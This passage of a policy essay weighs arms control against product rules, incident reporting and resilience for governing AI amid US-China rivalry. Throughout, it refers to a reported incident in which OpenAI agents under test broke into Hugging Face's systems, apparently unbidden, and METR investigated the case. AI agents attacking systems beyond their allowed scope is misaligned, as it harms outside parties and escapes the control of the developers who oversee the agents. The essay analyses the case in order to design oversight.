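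It is hard to say whose offense this was. OpenAI did not order the break-in, no customer asked for it and no government gained from it. Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio requires an attacker with a budget and a goal worth paying for. Treating the agents as the attacker and adding up their computing costs would give a poor measure of the danger. Defenders usually guess who might attack them by asking who would profit, but almost nobody outside the test had any use for details of its scorer. Threats of retaliation don't help much either, because no enemy government made a decision that a threat could have changed.

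Arms control can still be useful here, because potential enemies can use it to reduce dangers other than a deliberate attack. A Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, and five months later the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents. They still saw each other's missiles as a threat, but they agreed because fallout from an accident could reach either of them.

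A shared danger can justify an agreement between rivals. Suppose two rival states each run an AI project with a 4 percent chance of an accident that would make both states lose 100 units. Careful testing cuts the chance to 1 percent, but the state that tests loses 5 units from the delay. Neither will test alone, because it would lose 5 to avoid an expected loss of 3. If both test, each loses 5 but avoids an expected loss of 6, half of it because of the other's testing. Each would do better still by skipping its own tests while the other kept testing, so the agreement needs verification, just as a missile treaty does.

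How much rivals can help each other depends on the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. By that reasoning, American and Chinese laboratories could exchange general advice on isolating agents during tests fairly soon, but sharing safeguards that depend on how a particular model works would be much harder.

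Some researchers in the US and China are already in contact. In March 2026, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that such joint research survived the political freeze, although the two governments were not coordinating their regulations.

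One weakness of the nuclear precedent is that a government has a better chance of hiding an AI accident than a nuclear one. Swedish monitoring stations detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow admitted the accident, whereas an AI accident may leave evidence only on the computers of the company responsible and the victims.

### Companies that no treaty binds

Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves and kept them under tight control. McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that private industry has a much larger part in AI safety, and armed forces now depend on civilian innovation. Many AI experts also have ties to the companies that a treaty would restrict, whereas many of the scientists who shaped nuclear arms control worked on government programs.

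These companies also know most about what their systems have done. METR's team could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. On the day that report and OpenAI's own came out, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything. An American official who had to explain such an incident to Beijing would depend heavily on the company's account.

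Treaties can regulate private companies indirectly, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds only states, but it obliges them to declare commercial plants that make certain chemicals and to admit international inspectors. American chemical companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

That figure comes from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, which Perry World House and RAND commissioned. The collection's editors report broad agreement among the contributors that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose an "AI cartel", a club of leading states and companies that would try to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might agree to put a cryptographic watermark on every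 military system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and record its reasoning in a form people can check. Other countries would have to accept the same standards to receive advanced military AI or security guarantees.

The main model for the cartel is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate rules for civilian nuclear exports and place stricter limits on outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe use rockets to show that policy can make military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in silos to protect them, while civilian launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Observers could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the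 change for that purpose.

Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, such as wood from well-managed forests. Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from companies outside it. They can also provide things that companies can't, such as the customs checks in the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds from financing wars.

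Vaynman and Volpe admit that the cartel would fail if states could keep a lead secret for long or gain a large advantage from it, because states would then cheat. They add that states would be unlikely to cooperate if the rules exposed companies' secrets.

The watermark also identifies only the systems that a state admits are military. Its absence proves little, because an army could secretly use an unmarked commercial model. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting safeguards. That is plausible for nuclear material, which inspectors can measure, but less convincing for software that someone can copy and relabel in an afternoon. The cartel also would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which involved no weapon.

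A club also needs members who regard its rules as fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies Hatz reviews. China would probably see an AI cartel the same way unless it helped write the rules.

### The price of limits and the harms they miss

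Unlike a missile, a frontier model may also help a country's chemists do research and its students learn, so a country that gives one up may lose those benefits too. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make this difference central to their case in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Nuclear reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful almost everywhere. Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They accept that AI might make it easier to build terrible weapons, but argue that having more people with physics doctorates does too, and doctorates are not regulated as weapons.

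The more a limit costs the civilian economy, the greater the danger must be to justify it. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but costs the economy $200 billion in lost benefits. The delay is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than $20 trillion. If a narrower rule achieved the same reduction by restricting only one military use, at a cost of $2 billion, it would be worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than $200 billion.

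This argument favors narrow limits but does not rule out broad ones, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could easily cost more than $20 trillion. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed a huge civilian industry to keep operating because it restricted certain purposes and monitored the riskiest chemicals. This approach is harder to apply to AI, as the trouble with dual-use software showed, but a ban on letting a model order a nuclear launch would not hold back medicine.

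Arms control has much less to offer against everyday harms. The United States and China could keep every promise in a treaty while employers used AI to reject applicants unfairly, criminals used it to impersonate people's relatives, and police used it to track peaceful protesters. Some limits could also concentrate power. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that safety rules may protect leading companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market.

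A security model doesn't have to cover every harm, so its omissions are a serious objection only if it displaces other protections. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that it does: governments set up task forces on hypothetical future systems while workers and people under surveillance rely on outdated laws. The evidence is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required safety assessments of powerful models, but it also dealt with civil rights and the labor market. The article objects that the order mentioned these subjects but that its strongest measures dealt with other matters. Still, the order suggests that governments don't have to choose between security and other protections.

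### Does talk of an arms race help to start one?

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes the remark, describes how American companies have used fear of China to oppose regulation. For example, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

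Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri assumes for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country might permanently give up its rules for a lead of only months.

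A more radical charge is that talk of a race causes the race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that each country's spending looks aggressive to the other, which then spends more and makes the race seem to have been real all along. This is Jervis's security dilemma with words as one of its causes. Arbel and Tokson also deny that the race has a finish line. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods but showed rivals that the approach worked, and so where to look. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later.

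China's published plans give the charge some support. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. According to Transformer, the government has also made no concerted effort to centralize compute, which a state program to build AGI would need. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and a secret military program would not appear in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously seem to be racing, at least in public, but may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

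Talk of an AI race may already have had effects in China. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes that it is changing how officials, companies and the public in China and the United States understand the relationship between the two countries. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The line could affect Chinese policy in this way, though one complaint isn't enough to show that it has.

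A good reply is that states would compete whatever anyone called it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that governments invest in AI because it can greatly increase a state's power. Changing the vocabulary would not remove that incentive. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* likewise describes the competition as real, though harder to measure than a race to build battleships, which could be counted.

An older survey experiment gives only indirect evidence about the effect of race talk. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, American respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning, and some also read a short news article. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China had little effect. Support for more military spending on AI was 27 percent lower among those who read an article warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. So race talk can also frighten people into wanting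 restraint. But the experiment did not test the phrase "arms race" itself, because every respondent had read it, and the public does not set military budgets.

Most likely, the rivalry is real and the metaphor makes it worse. Arbel and Tokson are persuasive about ordinary technical leads but less so about AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter enormously, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

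Even people who accept that there is a race disagree about whether speed makes it more dangerous. In the Perry World House papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has come, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but rivals in a hurry have good reason to be secretive. Hatz describes a formal model that adds to Brundage's worry. In it, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investment in safety can even increase the risk by encouraging them to deploy immature systems sooner.

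Arms control assumes rivals, as an arms race does, but Schelling wanted the rivals to cooperate, so arms control isn't part of the problem. McNamara, who thinks talk of a race leads to unsafe AI, recommends another Cold War idea, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction. One side makes a small concession, announces it, and makes another if the rival responds. A government could start by dropping the word "dominance" from its plans, which it could do without losing anything.

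### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with early control of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, or safety rules within a country. Most scholars in the review agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, but they see a danger of arms races in its military uses.

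Critics of the nuclear comparison usually object that AI is software, changes quickly, belongs largely to companies and has had no Hiroshima to persuade everyone of the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides precise terms for strategic problems and helps people avoid policies that failed before. Hatz also argues that it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy.

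That is partly convincing. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning whether or not chips resemble uranium. But if nuclear policies that suit AI and those that don't both count as lessons, no difference between the two fields could count against the comparison. The selection of works may also favor the comparison. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, which probably excluded some people who thought the comparison was a waste of time.

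The most optimistic works in the review are about safety rules within a country. They draw on nuclear power stations, airlines and drug companies, and have little to do with weapons.

### Product rules, incident reports and resilience

Each of the main alternatives handles a problem that arms control handles badly, and each has a gap of its own.

| Model | Problem it handles best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
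| Arms control | Fear between rival states, especially over nuclear forces | Everyday harms, and accidents that stay within one country |
| Product regulation | Foreseeable harm from a company's models, including fraud and discrimination | Foreign developers and the government's own armed forces |
| Incident reporting | Surprising failures that could happen again elsewhere | It starts only after a failure or a near miss |
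| Public resilience | Harm that gets past the other safeguards, whoever caused it | Threats that arrive faster than people can prepare |

Horowitz and Kahn prefer **product regulation** and shared technical standards, modeled on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Nuclear regulators require operators to show that their risks stay below a set limit, and Hatz's review includes several proposals to require the same of AI developers. But a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

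Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to avoid that gap by regulating companies instead of models. Models change almost weekly, and thresholds based on size did not account for reasoning models. Rules for a company could cover everything it builds, including models that only its own staff use. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that volunteered and met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers might compete by being lenient, which the plan tries to prevent. The legal protection would not cover a case like Hugging Face, where no customer misused anything, so companies would still have a financial reason to control their own agents.

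**Incident reporting** is the best response to harm that nobody intended. After an air crash, independent investigators look for the cause and publish it so other airlines can avoid the same mistake. They do not need the airline's invitation, but METR needed one from OpenAI, and it acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its decisions in drafting the report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A law could require this access, though it would also have to protect trade secrets.

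**Public resilience** works even when no one knows who is to blame. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent. Resilience also needs no agreement with other governments. Toner considers it more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation as a response to misuse. But it can't compensate someone an algorithm has unfairly refused a job, and no amount of preparation would make a nuclear war tolerable.

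*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines several of these models. National regulators could require risk assessments and advance approval, an international agency would harmonize and monitor their rules, and a treaty on advanced chips would support both. This would connect rules for companies with commitments between states. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips can serve the role that uranium does in nuclear arms control, since smugglers already bring advanced chips into China. Belfield also discusses an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop AI, which could revive the suspicion that defeated the Baruch Plan.

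A looser combination could start with incident reports. Each country would define by law which events a company must report, and it would give an investigator the access METR wants. Most reports would stay within the country, where regulators could use them to tighten testing rules and potential victims could fix the weaknesses the incidents exposed. The government would tell its rival only about events that had spread abroad or that the rival might mistake for an attack.

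Such rules would define what counts as an incident, which the September 2026 channel does not do. They could also make the channel's messages easier to believe, because an investigation would produce records that are hard for an attacker to fake, especially if the rival's experts could question the investigators. Beijing might still doubt that an American investigator was independent, and Washington would have even more reason to doubt a Chinese one.
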